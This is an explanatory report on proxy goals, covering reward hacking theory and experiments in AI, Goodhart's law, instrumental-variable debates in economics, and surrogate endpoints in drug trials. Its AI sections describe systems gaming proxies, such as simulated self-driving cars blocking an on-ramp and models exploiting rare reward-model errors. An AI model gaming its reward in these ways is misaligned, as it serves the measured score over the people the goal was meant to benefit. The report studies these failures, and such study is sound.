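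*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) examines a scoring system that advises a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, on releasing people before trial. The system gives points for things such as a pending charge or earlier violent convictions, and it flags anyone with 4 or more points as at higher risk of committing a new violent crime. Because the system always follows this rule, the 1,891 cases in the data include no flagged person with 3 points and no unflagged person with 5. The data therefore can't directly show what a different threshold would do, even though an experiment randomised whether the judge saw the scores.

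To fill the gap, Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed that the effect of a flag changes only gradually from one score to the next, which gives a range for the effects nobody has observed. They then looked for the threshold with the best worst-case result. Because they could always keep the existing threshold, the new rule can't do worse if the assumption is right and sampling error is negligible. They also prove a limit on how far the new rule can fall short of the best possible one, and this limit grows with the remaining uncertainty. In a numerical illustration, the new rule improved results by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best possible rule.

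In the real data, the safe rule depended on how bad a violent crime is considered compared with an unnecessary flag. If the crime is between 1 and 11 times as bad, the rule flags only people with 6 points, which cuts the number of flags by 95%. From 11 times upwards, it keeps the old threshold of 4. The effect of removing flags is uncertain, and the worse a crime is considered, the more that uncertainty counts against any change, so keeping the threshold isn't evidence that flags prevent violent crime. The result also depends on an 80% confidence level and a rule of thumb for how gradually effects change, though Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the overall pattern held when they varied both.

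They also studied the system's advice on bail. The system recommends cash bail whenever either of two other risk scores is above 4, so the data contain nobody with such a score for whom it recommended release on a signed promise. Greater leniency might have been better or worse, but the data can't show which, and they don't rule out that it would lead to many more violent crimes. Unless a violent crime is counted as no worse than bail itself, any change that the method could certify as safe would have to make the advice stricter. In the end the effects were too small and uncertain to justify any change, so the method kept the existing advice.

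### When a mistake cannot be undone

The system that Ni and colleagues tested could tolerate a few bad tries. In the game that Bengio and colleagues used to test their guardrail, a single explosion ended play, so an agent could not use what it learned from the mistake. The case for choosing by the guaranteed result is much stronger when an error is both permanent and very large.

Maximin is right when one option is certain to be good enough and falling short would be ruinous. Suppose a regulator will close the clinic for good if fewer than half of its patients are well. A is certain to pass, but B might fail. If staying open is all that matters, no option can do better than A, so the largest regret from choosing A is zero. Manski notes that maximin and minimax regret agree when the best achievable result is the same in every possible case, as it is here.

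In less stark cases, the clinic can give irreversible losses extra weight in its goal and keep a less extreme rule than maximin. Suppose it counts each patient it might lose by choosing B as k times each patient it might lose by choosing A. B's largest regret is then 0.28 × k, and A's is still 0.42, so if everyone must get the same version, the clinic would choose A under minimax regret once k is above 1.5. The clinic can defend or revise its choice of k. Under maximin it would choose A at any value of k, even if the two kinds of loss mattered equally.

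Caution also relies on past practice having been good. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained pessimistic systems to control a simulated hopping robot, using data in which they had replaced the correct rewards with zeros, random numbers or the same rewards with their signs reversed. Many of the robots still hopped well, often better than the ones that had produced the data. Pessimism kept the systems in situations that the data covered. Recordings of this kind often stop after a failure, so staying in the situations they cover also tends to prevent failure.

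Li and colleagues see this as a safety advantage, and it is one if the data contain only safe behaviour. But the robots hopped well even when their stated goal was the opposite of what the designers wanted, so the data influenced them more than the goal did. Li and colleagues warn that if the data are biased against the user's intention, even the correct reward won't produce the right behaviour. A pessimistic medical system that learned from doctors who rarely offered a useful treatment would probably rarely offer it either.

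Keeping the familiar option can cause permanent losses as well. With A, up to 46 of every 100 patients may still be ill, and B might have helped most of them. If their illness does lasting damage, the clinic can't undo it by switching to B later.

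## What happens to the parts of a goal that are left unmeasured?

So far the clinic has chosen between two finished versions of its AI. Suppose it now trains a new version to earn higher approval ratings. The training doesn't reward better health, so its effect on patients' health depends on how health is linked to approval. Patients might end up about as healthy as if the clinic had trained for health directly, which would make the neglect harmless. Their health might improve less than it could have, which would be lost value. Or they might end up sicker than before the training, which would be active damage. Researchers have models that predict each result, and the models differ mainly in their assumptions.

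People who expect the unmeasured parts of a goal to suffer often cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a good measure stops being one once people make it their target. The law began as a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording it and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. In a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that machine learning could make society much better at achieving what it can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than at achieving what is harder to measure, such as less crime. But a measure can become less informative without the goal getting any worse, so we can't tell from the law alone what will happen to patients' health.

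### Rewarding one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers based on test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever was on the test.

In the model, a worker divides effort between task 1, which the employer can measure with some error, and task 2, which the employer can't measure at all. The employer pays a fixed sum plus α for each unit of measured performance. The worker then chooses the efforts that give the best pay after subtracting their personal cost, C. If the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate for the employer to offer is

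α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly the cost of extra effort on each task rises, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. The denominator allows for risk, where r is the worker's dislike of uncertain pay and σ² is the measurement error.

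Suppose task 2 can't be measured, the worker doesn't mind risk (r = 0), and extra effort on either task is worth 1 per unit. If effort on one task makes the other neither harder nor easier (C₁₂ = 0), the best rate of pay for task 1 is 1. If the tasks compete for the same attention, so that C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the best rate falls to 0.5. If doing one task makes the other easier, so that C₁₂ is minus half of C₂₂, it rises to 1.5.

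Sometimes the best bonus for measured work is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how careful the builder is. They assume that the builder finds an hour spent on speed exactly as burdensome as an hour spent on care, that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that a careless job is worthless. Any bonus for speed then draws all the effort away from care, so a fixed fee is best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting jobs, so that one worker does the measurable tasks with strong incentives and another does the rest.

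*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that a perfect reward, like a complete contract, is routinely impossible, so designers should plan for a gap between the reward and what they want. The parallel isn't exact, because a builder on a fixed fee still builds, whereas an AI that gets no reward in training doesn't change. The nearest equivalent of a weak incentive is to train the AI less, or to keep it close to an existing system.

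### From neglect to damage

The loss from leaving part of a goal unmeasured depends heavily on how the measured and unmeasured parts are linked. In an invented example, the two parts compete for an AI's ten units of effort, and the value of its work is √m + √u, where m and u are the units spent on the measured and unmeasured parts. An even split gives √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. If training rewards only the measured part, the AI spends all ten units there and the value is √10 ≈ 3.16, a loss of 29%.

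Now suppose each unit of effort on m also produces s units of u. For example, checking a patient's medicines might improve the explanation the patient gets. Putting all the effort into m then gives √10 + √(10s).

| Spillover s | Everything into m | Best possible split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | 4.47 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 4.16 | 4.59 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 4.58 | 4.74 | 4% |
| 0.38 | 5.12 | 5.12 | 0% |

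Moving the last bit of effort from m to u stops being worthwhile when the spillover s satisfies √s = 1 − s, which gives s ≈ 0.38. Above that level, rewarding only the measured part is the best policy, and neglecting the unmeasured part does no harm. Even a spillover of 0.1 removes about two thirds of the percentage loss from rewarding only the measured part.

Even with no spillover, 3.16 is better than the zero the AI would have produced by doing nothing. Neglecting u causes damage only if there is already some u to lose. Suppose 16 units of u exist before the AI starts, and each unit of m uses up 1.6 of them. The value then falls from 4 to 3.16 once all ten units have gone into m.

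*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of what happens to the unmeasured parts of a goal. In the model, people care about several features of the world, limited resources force tradeoffs among them, and an AI maximizes a proxy that includes only some of them. If the AI settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the AI could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

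One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and the AI maximizes a proxy, revenue plus engagement. As the AI shifts resources, the total can first rise from 18 to 20, when all four features are at 5, so the company's early results would look excellent. If the AI continues, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.07 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1.

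The damage stops there because lowering a feature below zero wouldn't free any more resources in this example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when damage is unlimited, meaning that the AI eventually takes people below any given level of value if at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because the proxy's gains become worth less and less while the sacrifices continue.

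Both results assume that the AI can always lower an omitted feature and that doing so frees resources for the proxy. This assumption fails when there is a spillover, because if work on m automatically produces u, the AI can't reduce u to nothing while m is high. The theorem is therefore a good reason to worry about features that compete with the proxy, but it doesn't show that leaving something out is always harmful.

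### Could a better proxy rule out damage?

If some proxies are harmless, a designer might hope to find one that never rewards a change for the worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true goal.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because a plan that scores higher than another must clean at least one more of the counted rooms. If the other plan also cleans the kitchen, that can at most make the two plans equally good.

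That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. If it always cleans only the attic, it scores 1. If it always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times in ten, it scores 0.9, although it cleans 1.9 rooms on average. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever an agent can use any random policy, the only unhackable proxies are those that give every policy the same score and those that rank every policy exactly as the true goal does. Considering only policies that are nearly the best on the proxy doesn't help.

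They prove that other unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies, such as A and B. But the clinic can't use the theorem to find out whether approval is one of them.

A hackable proxy does not necessarily cause damage or lost value. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true goal, even if the difference is tiny and training might never produce those policies. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, but they conclude that the proxy's design alone cannot guarantee that hacking won't happen. That guarantee requires limiting which policies the AI can adopt or how hard it optimizes.

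### When to stop

Limiting optimization is promising because pursuing a proxy often helps at first. Suppose a walker wants to go north but is rewarded for going north-east. In an open field, walking north-east also takes the walker north. Then the walker reaches a wall that runs slightly south of east. Following it eastwards still earns some reward, but it takes the walker south, away from the goal.

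Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same thing happens in training. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a many-sided shape, and a reward is a direction across it. Training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches an edge, then along the edge, where the true reward may fall. They trained policies in small simulated worlds using proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They measured the fall from the peak, so a policy could lose true reward and still end up no worse than it started.

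They also derive a stopping rule, which requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy gained per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the highest possible rate. For the walker, θ is 45° and sin θ is about 0.71. If the wall runs 20° south of east, following it raises the proxy at only about 0.42 times the highest rate, so the walker should stop at the wall.

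The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It is a maximin rule that protects against the worst true reward within the angle θ, so it often stops while the actual true reward is still rising. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to existing behaviour, such as ordinary human driving. They call a reward a proxy only if it is positively correlated with the true reward under that behaviour, and they say hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than the existing behaviour did. This definition counts active damage but not lost value. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and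 colleagues' and proves that its own corrected proxy can't be hacked in this weaker sense.

In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for how quickly people complete their journeys, as long as cars behave normally. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained self-driving cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked a motorway on-ramp. Traffic already on the motorway moved faster, while the drivers on the ramp were stuck.

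To prevent this, they limit how far the new behaviour can move from the old. Their theorem guarantees that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The gains in proxy and true reward are both measured in standard deviations under the existing behaviour, r is the correlation between the two rewards, and χ² measures how much the mix of situations and actions has changed. Suppose half of an AI's actions earn approval, and a new version takes each approved action twice as often and drops the rest. The proxy gain and χ² are then both 1. With r = 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. With r = 0.3, the guaranteed rise is only about 0.15. If the same proxy gain required a larger change, with χ² = 4, the guarantee at r = 0.8 would allow the true reward to fall by up to 0.25 standard deviations.

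The experiments compared these approaches by true reward, where higher is better:

| Simulation | Existing behaviour | Proxy without limits | Proxy with limited change | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

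Without limits, the proxy made outcomes worse in every row, although most of these simulations were already known examples of reward hacking, so they don't show how common it is. With limits, the same proxies did better than the existing behaviour. In the pandemic simulation, though, they missed most of the possible improvement because the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. The results with limits are also a best case, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths of limit and reported the one with the best true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the limit that way.

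### How errors behave at the extremes

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that KL divergence, the usual penalty for moving a language model away from its earlier behaviour, can fail if the proxy's errors are occasionally enormous.

Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in 100,000 by 1,000 points. If training makes such answers appear once in every 100, the average score rises by 10 points and the penalty is about 0.06. If the reward model instead overrates one answer in ten million by 10,000 points, making such answers appear once in every 1,000 also raises the average by 10, but the penalty is about 0.008. By exploiting ever rarer and larger errors, a model can raise its score without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero. Almost all its answers stay the same, so true quality ends up no better than before. Users then don't get the improvement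 they hoped for, but the theorem doesn't imply that they are harmed.

Errors this extreme are called heavy-tailed. Extreme errors are much rarer when the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if light-tailed errors are also independent of true quality, quality can keep rising as the penalty weakens. They tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. A reward limited to a fixed range, such as a verifier's 0 or 1, can't have a heavy tail, but it can still be inaccurate, as it was for the model that learned to write "python".

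The independence assumption is just as important. Suppose answers of average quality sometimes get scores that are far too high or too low, while very good and very bad answers always get the right score. The proxy is then correct on average at every level of quality. Yet Kwa and colleagues show that the highest-scoring answers can be of only average quality, because large errors produce most of the highest scores. They suspect that some dependence of this kind between error and quality explains why earlier experiments found quality falling under heavy optimization, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed.

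El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a *benign* form, in which the proxy becomes uninformative but the goal keeps improving. This happens when the goal and the error both follow normal distributions. With a the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, selecting cases whose proxy score is above a high threshold m gives an average goal of about

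(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c) × m

With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, this is 0.8m. As m grows, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases falls towards zero, but the goal rises without limit. The formula is negative only if a + c is negative, in which case the proxy was negatively correlated with the goal from the start and was unsuitable.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct an example in which selecting the highest proxy scores drives the goal to its minimum, because the errors are heavy-tailed and the largest ones tend to occur where the goal is lowest. This could happen at the clinic if the advice that pleased patients most were mainly false reassurance for people who were seriously ill.

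### Very capable systems

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy make the bleakest prediction in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They study an AI that knows exactly how its environment works and maximizes a fixed proxy for how good the outcome is. They argue that an AI acting at random is usually useless but harmless, because causing a disaster takes skill, while a very capable AI with an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world in ways that people almost certainly wouldn't like. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a safety threshold set between the outcomes these two AIs would produce.

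Their main theorem gives the least information about people's true preferences that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information in bits ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable AI could bring about any one outcome. D grows as the threshold rises above what an arbitrary objective would achieve. If an arbitrary objective scores about 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least four billion bits. That is only 500 megabytes, but people would have to make at least four billion comparisons to supply it if each comparison gives at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind, with terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes.

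Nobody has measured D or p for a real system. The theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. An extension lets outcomes in the same group share a value, but still assumes that the values of different groups are unrelated. Human preferences are much more regular, since someone who objects to a blackout in one city will object to a blackout in another. Marklund and colleagues doubt that such regularity would remove the problem, but leave a fuller treatment to later work. The theorem makes active damage by extremely capable systems a serious possibility, but doesn't show that it is likely.

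The theorem also applies to goals that are hard to check. "Well after a year" leaves out most of what people care about, so an AI powerful enough to meet the theorem's assumptions could be dangerous with that goal too.

### Can a proxy be safe enough?

A developer might accept all of this and still expect a proxy to work, because training is limited in practice, improving one part of a goal often improves others, and developers can use more than one measure.

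Using more measures helps. In the content example, maximizing one of the four features leaves a total of 10, maximizing two leaves 14.1, three 17.3, and all four 20. But the system started at 18, so maximizing three features still leaves the company slightly worse off. Combining several measures of the same thing, which Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest as future work, can also cancel out their errors if those errors are unrelated. If patients give higher ratings, come back more often and recommend the clinic more whenever the AI sounds confident, averaging the three measures won't remove the effect of confidence.

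Spillovers can make the neglect harmless, as the table for m and u shows, and under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, incentives should be stronger when tasks help each other. But a spillover may exist only for ordinary behaviour. Higher speeds went with shorter journeys until the cars learned to exploit the on-ramp. A developer therefore needs a reason to think the link will survive training, such as knowing that the AI can't get a high score without doing the unmeasured work.

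The theorems give the most support to limited optimization. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, optimizing even a proxy with very little information about people's preferences can leave people better off than they were at the start, if the AI's capability is limited by the right amount. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it can also help to keep changing the proxy. If the AI doesn't waste resources, the proxy should contain the features that people would currently gain most from raising. In the content example, these are revenue and engagement at first, so the company's proxy is right only until all four features reach 5. If the AI can also hold the omitted features constant, every increase in a suitable proxy makes people better off.

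However, somebody has to notice when the features reach 5, and two of them are hard or impossible to measure. The other guarantees have similar requirements. Karwowski and colleagues' guarantee requires a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true goal, and Laidlaw and colleagues' requires the correlation between them. Missing outcomes can also make that correlation impossible to determine. At least 30% of B's patients approved of its advice but never answered the follow-up call. If all of them are ill, and the missing patients who disapproved are all well, approval of B's advice is correlated with worse health. The clinic's records are also compatible with a correlation with better health, so they don't show whether approval counts as a proxy in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. Even if it does, their theorem guarantees nothing about replacing B with A if A gives advice that B never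 would, because χ² is then infinite.

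## What happened when economics and medicine chose questions they could answer?

Economists and medical researchers have often replaced the quantity they wanted with one they could measure precisely. Economists have mostly done this by averaging the outcome they cared about over a different group of people, while drug researchers have mostly measured a different outcome in the same patients. Both fields have made these substitutions for long enough to show when they help and when they go badly wrong.

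### The effect on people whom a lottery moves

The economist Joshua Angrist studied how military service affects men's later earnings. Simply comparing veterans with other men isn't convincing, because the two groups may differ in health, schooling and much else. But during the Vietnam War, the United States used a lottery to decide which men were eligible for the draft. Angrist used the lottery as an *instrument*, which is something that changes people's chances of getting a treatment but affects the outcome only through the treatment.

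Eligibility alone did not determine who served. Some men, called always-takers, would have volunteered whatever their lottery number. Never-takers, such as men in poor health, would not have served under any number. *Compliers* served if the lottery made them eligible and not otherwise. The method also assumes that nobody did the opposite, serving only if he was ineligible.

In an invented example, 35% of eligible men serve and 20% of the others do, and eligible men later earn $300 a year less on average. The lottery doesn't change what always-takers and never-takers do, so it doesn't change their earnings. The whole difference must come from the compliers, who are 15% of all men:

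effect on compliers = −$300 ÷ (0.35 − 0.20) = −$2,000

This is the *local average treatment effect*, or LATE, which Angrist and Guido Imbens introduced in 1994. If the assumptions hold, the only error in the estimate is sampling error. They could fail if, for example, some men stayed in college to avoid the draft and earned more as a result. Even if they hold, the estimate leaves out 85% of the men, and nobody can tell which men were compliers, because an eligible man who served might have volunteered anyway.

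If service affected everyone equally, the −$2,000 figure would apply to all men. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* calls the same assumption generally unrealistic in medicine, since sicker patients may benefit more or less than others. In *Never Too Late Part 2*, Bellemare (2012) quotes a reanalysis of two political science experiments in which the LATE differed considerably from the average effect on everyone.

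### Is an answer about compliers better than nothing?

The economist Angus Deaton thinks economists often skip deciding what they want to know. In *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development* (2010), he imagines World Bank economists asking whether new railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities. Their instrument is a government decision to designate some cities as infrastructure zones. The local average treatment effect (LATE) is then the average effect in cities that built a station because of the designation. It is not the average for all cities, or even for all the designated ones, since some of those would have built a station anyway. Using an earthquake that destroyed some stations as the instrument would give an average over a different set of cities.

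So the choice of instrument determines the question. Deaton compares this to people who have some control over a light but "choose to let it fall where it may", then say that whatever it illuminates is what they were looking for. He accepts that the answer is local, but objects that nobody specified the group beforehand and that averaging hides why stations help some cities more than others, which a government would need to know before building more.

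Heckman and Urzua (2010), in *Comparing IV with structural models*, start from what they call Marschak's Maxim, the principle that researchers should choose a method for its ability to answer a well-posed economic question with minimal assumptions. They show that simple instruments can mislead when people have more than two options. Financial Access Initiative's *Of Instrumental Variables and Sample Definition* gives the example of students who can finish high school, take an equivalency exam or drop out. A policy that makes finishing easier may attract some students who would have dropped out and others who would have taken the exam. The estimate then combines the effects for both groups, and a government interested in only one of those effects can't isolate it without further assumptions.

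In *Better LATE Than Nothing*, Imbens (2009) replies that the LATE was never meant to be the main quantity of interest. Researchers report it because the data contain little credible information about everyone else. No lottery number puts never-takers in the army, so any estimate of how service would affect them comes from assumptions. Sometimes compliers are the right group to study, for example if a government wants to compensate men for being forced to serve.

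Imbens accepts the case for reporting bounds on the average effect for everyone, but wants the LATE reported too. He describes a drug trial in which those bounds are −25 to +25 percentage points of survival, whether the effect on compliers is −12.5 points or +12.5. This can happen if half the patients refuse the drug. Suppose 37.5% of the refusers survive without it. The drug's effect on them could then be anything from −37.5 to +62.5 points, and averaging this with −12.5 for the compliers gives −25 to +25. If 62.5% of the refusers survive and the effect on compliers is +12.5, the range for everyone is the same. (The figures in a footnote to Imbens's working paper do not give that range in both cases, but these do.)

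A health service that reported only the range would leave out useful information. If it plans to offer the drug much as the trial did, the refusers will refuse again, and the sign of the effect on compliers shows whether the offer will save lives. If it plans to make the drug compulsory, it also needs to know the drug's effect on refusers, which the trial can't measure. Manski goes too far in saying that local average treatment effects are not relevant to policy, because their relevance depends on whether the policy will change the behaviour of the same people as the instrument did.

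The dispute has softened somewhat. Deaton (2019), in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, writes that supporters and critics of randomized trials have learned from each other. Imbens had already worried that the demand for credible estimates might lead researchers to avoid important questions that experiments can't easily answer, such as the effects of mergers or of macroeconomic policy. That danger matters more for this report than how to interpret any one estimate.

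### Moving the goalposts

To compare treated and untreated people fairly, researchers need enough similar people in both groups. When some types of people almost always or almost never get the treatment, the estimate of the average effect for everyone can become very imprecise. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) propose switching to the population whose average effect the data can estimate most precisely.

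They illustrate this with men and women. Suppose a study has 100 of each, treatment is random within each sex, and individual health scores have a standard deviation of 10. For each sex, the standard error of the estimated treatment effect, which measures its typical sampling error, is 10 × √(1/treated + 1/untreated), where "treated" and "untreated" are the numbers of people in each group.

| | Treated | Untreated | True effect | Standard error |
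|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 50 | +6 | 2.0 |
| Women | 2 | 98 | −4 | 7.1 |
| Men and women equally | 52 | 148 | +1 | 3.7 |

Dropping the women removes half the data but still cuts the standard error from 3.7 to 2.0. It also changes the true answer from +1 to +6. A doctor who applied the new answer to everyone would harm the women, on average, even though the narrower confidence interval makes that answer look more reliable.

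Crump and colleagues also derive weights that minimize the standard error without dropping anyone. In the example, these weights are 93% for men and 7% for women, so women stay in the study but have little effect on the result. With these weights, the standard error is 1.9 and the true answer is about +5.3.

When people differ in many characteristics, researchers summarize those characteristics with the *propensity score*, the chance that a person who has them gets the treatment. Crump and colleagues show that dropping everyone whose score is below 0.1 or above 0.9 comes close to the best possible precision in a wide range of cases. The rule doesn't depend on outcomes, so a researcher can't use it to pick a group with a convenient result.

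They applied it to a well-known dataset on job training, which combines 185 trainees with 2,490 people from a national survey. In the year before the programme, the trainees had earned about $1,500 and the survey members about $19,000. For all 2,675 people, the estimated effect on annual earnings was −$14,750 with a standard error of $637,900, which is too imprecise to be useful. After the cut, 226 people remained, and the estimate was −$740 with a standard error of $1,260.

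The cut makes the estimate far more precise, but it removed 87 of the 185 trainees. Of these, 75 had scores above 0.9, so typical of trainees that the survey contained hardly anyone like them. A researcher asking whether training helps the people who usually get it would most want to keep these 75. Crump and colleagues have a separate rule for that question, which keeps people with low scores and drops only those with the highest.

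They are open about all this, starting with the title. They say they have no intrinsic interest in the remaining group and recommend reporting its estimate alongside the original one. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) warn that such changes can still make a study less useful for policy, because the remaining people may not represent the population policymakers care about.

Researchers can sometimes gain precision without changing the question. *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* (Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the usual practice of removing people with extreme scores as "I love the parameter I'm near". The paper's method also removes these people, but then estimates what they would have contributed from the pattern among people with similar scores. In a study of 401(k) plans (American retirement accounts), the standard method implied that taking part reduced people's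 savings by $13,042. Much of this came from two people with weights of about 31 and 98. The corrected estimate was a gain of $8,864.

This correction assumes that the pattern continues smoothly to the most extreme scores, and by the law of decreasing credibility, that assumption also makes its conclusions less credible. The "original" question in the 401(k) study was itself about a local average treatment effect (LATE), the average effect for people who take part only if they are eligible.

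### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

LATEs and trimmed averages at least measure the outcome people care about, but drug trials often replace that outcome with a *surrogate endpoint*, a proxy such as blood pressure or tumour size that responds sooner than survival does.

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs, such as encainide and flecainide, that suppressed these beats effectively. Many doctors reasonably assumed that the drugs would also prevent deaths, and prescribed them for that purpose. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored a trial to test this assumption.

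The trial enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Before the main comparison, every patient tried one or more of the drugs. The researchers then randomly assigned patients to keep taking a drug or to take a placebo, but only if that drug had suppressed at least 80% of their extra beats. This design favoured the drugs, because it excluded patients in whom they failed to improve the surrogate.

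In April 1989, less than two years after enrolment began, the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. Echt and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported the deaths over an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
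| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs killed about five patients in every hundred who took them. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were more than twice as common among patients who took them. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, which seemed safer. That part also ended early, after 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest in the first two weeks of treatment, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

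### When can a surrogate replace the real outcome?

In the year the trial stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a criterion for valid surrogates in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). The surrogate must predict the real outcome, and it must capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

In other words, once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about survival. The following invented figures break the rule:

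| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Extra beats suppressed | 50% | 90% |
| Survival if suppressed | 98% | 92% |
| Survival if not suppressed | 94% | 88% |
| Overall survival | 96% | 91.6% |

The drug reduces survival, even though it improves the surrogate and patients with suppressed beats live longer in both columns. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this combination the *surrogate paradox* in *Criteria for Surrogate End Points*. If Prentice's criterion had held, survival on the drug would have been 0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 94% = 97.6%.

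In the table, the drug harms patients in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) describes two other ways the paradox can arise. A healthy heart might cause both a regular heartbeat and a long life, so the two would be correlated even if forcing the heartbeat to be regular is harmful. Or a treatment might improve the surrogate in most patients, for whom it matters little, and worsen it in the few for whom it matters a lot.

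Researchers can check Prentice's criterion only by recording the real outcome for both treatments, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Even after they have done this for one drug, they still have to assume that the next drug will behave the same way.

Some drugs that lower LDL cholesterol save lives, but others do not. In 1994 the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study reported that simvastatin, a statin, had lowered LDL by 35%, and that 182 of 2,221 patients taking it had died, compared with 256 of 2,223 on placebo. Later trials of statins also found fewer heart attacks and strokes, which makes LDL one of the better surrogates in medicine, meaning measurements used in place of health outcomes. Torcetrapib, a different type of drug, lowered LDL by about 25% and raised the supposedly protective HDL by 72%. Yet *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary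 Events* (Barter et al., 2007) reported that, in a trial of about 15,000 people, 93 people taking the drug died, compared with 59 in the control group. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which a trial that measured only cholesterol would have missed.

There is much less evidence for most surrogates than for LDL. In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments*, Wallach, Yoon and colleagues (2024) looked at 37 surrogates that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, they found no published meta-analysis testing whether treatments that improve the surrogate also improve patients' health. Those 22 may still be reliable, but nobody who uses them can say how often they fail.

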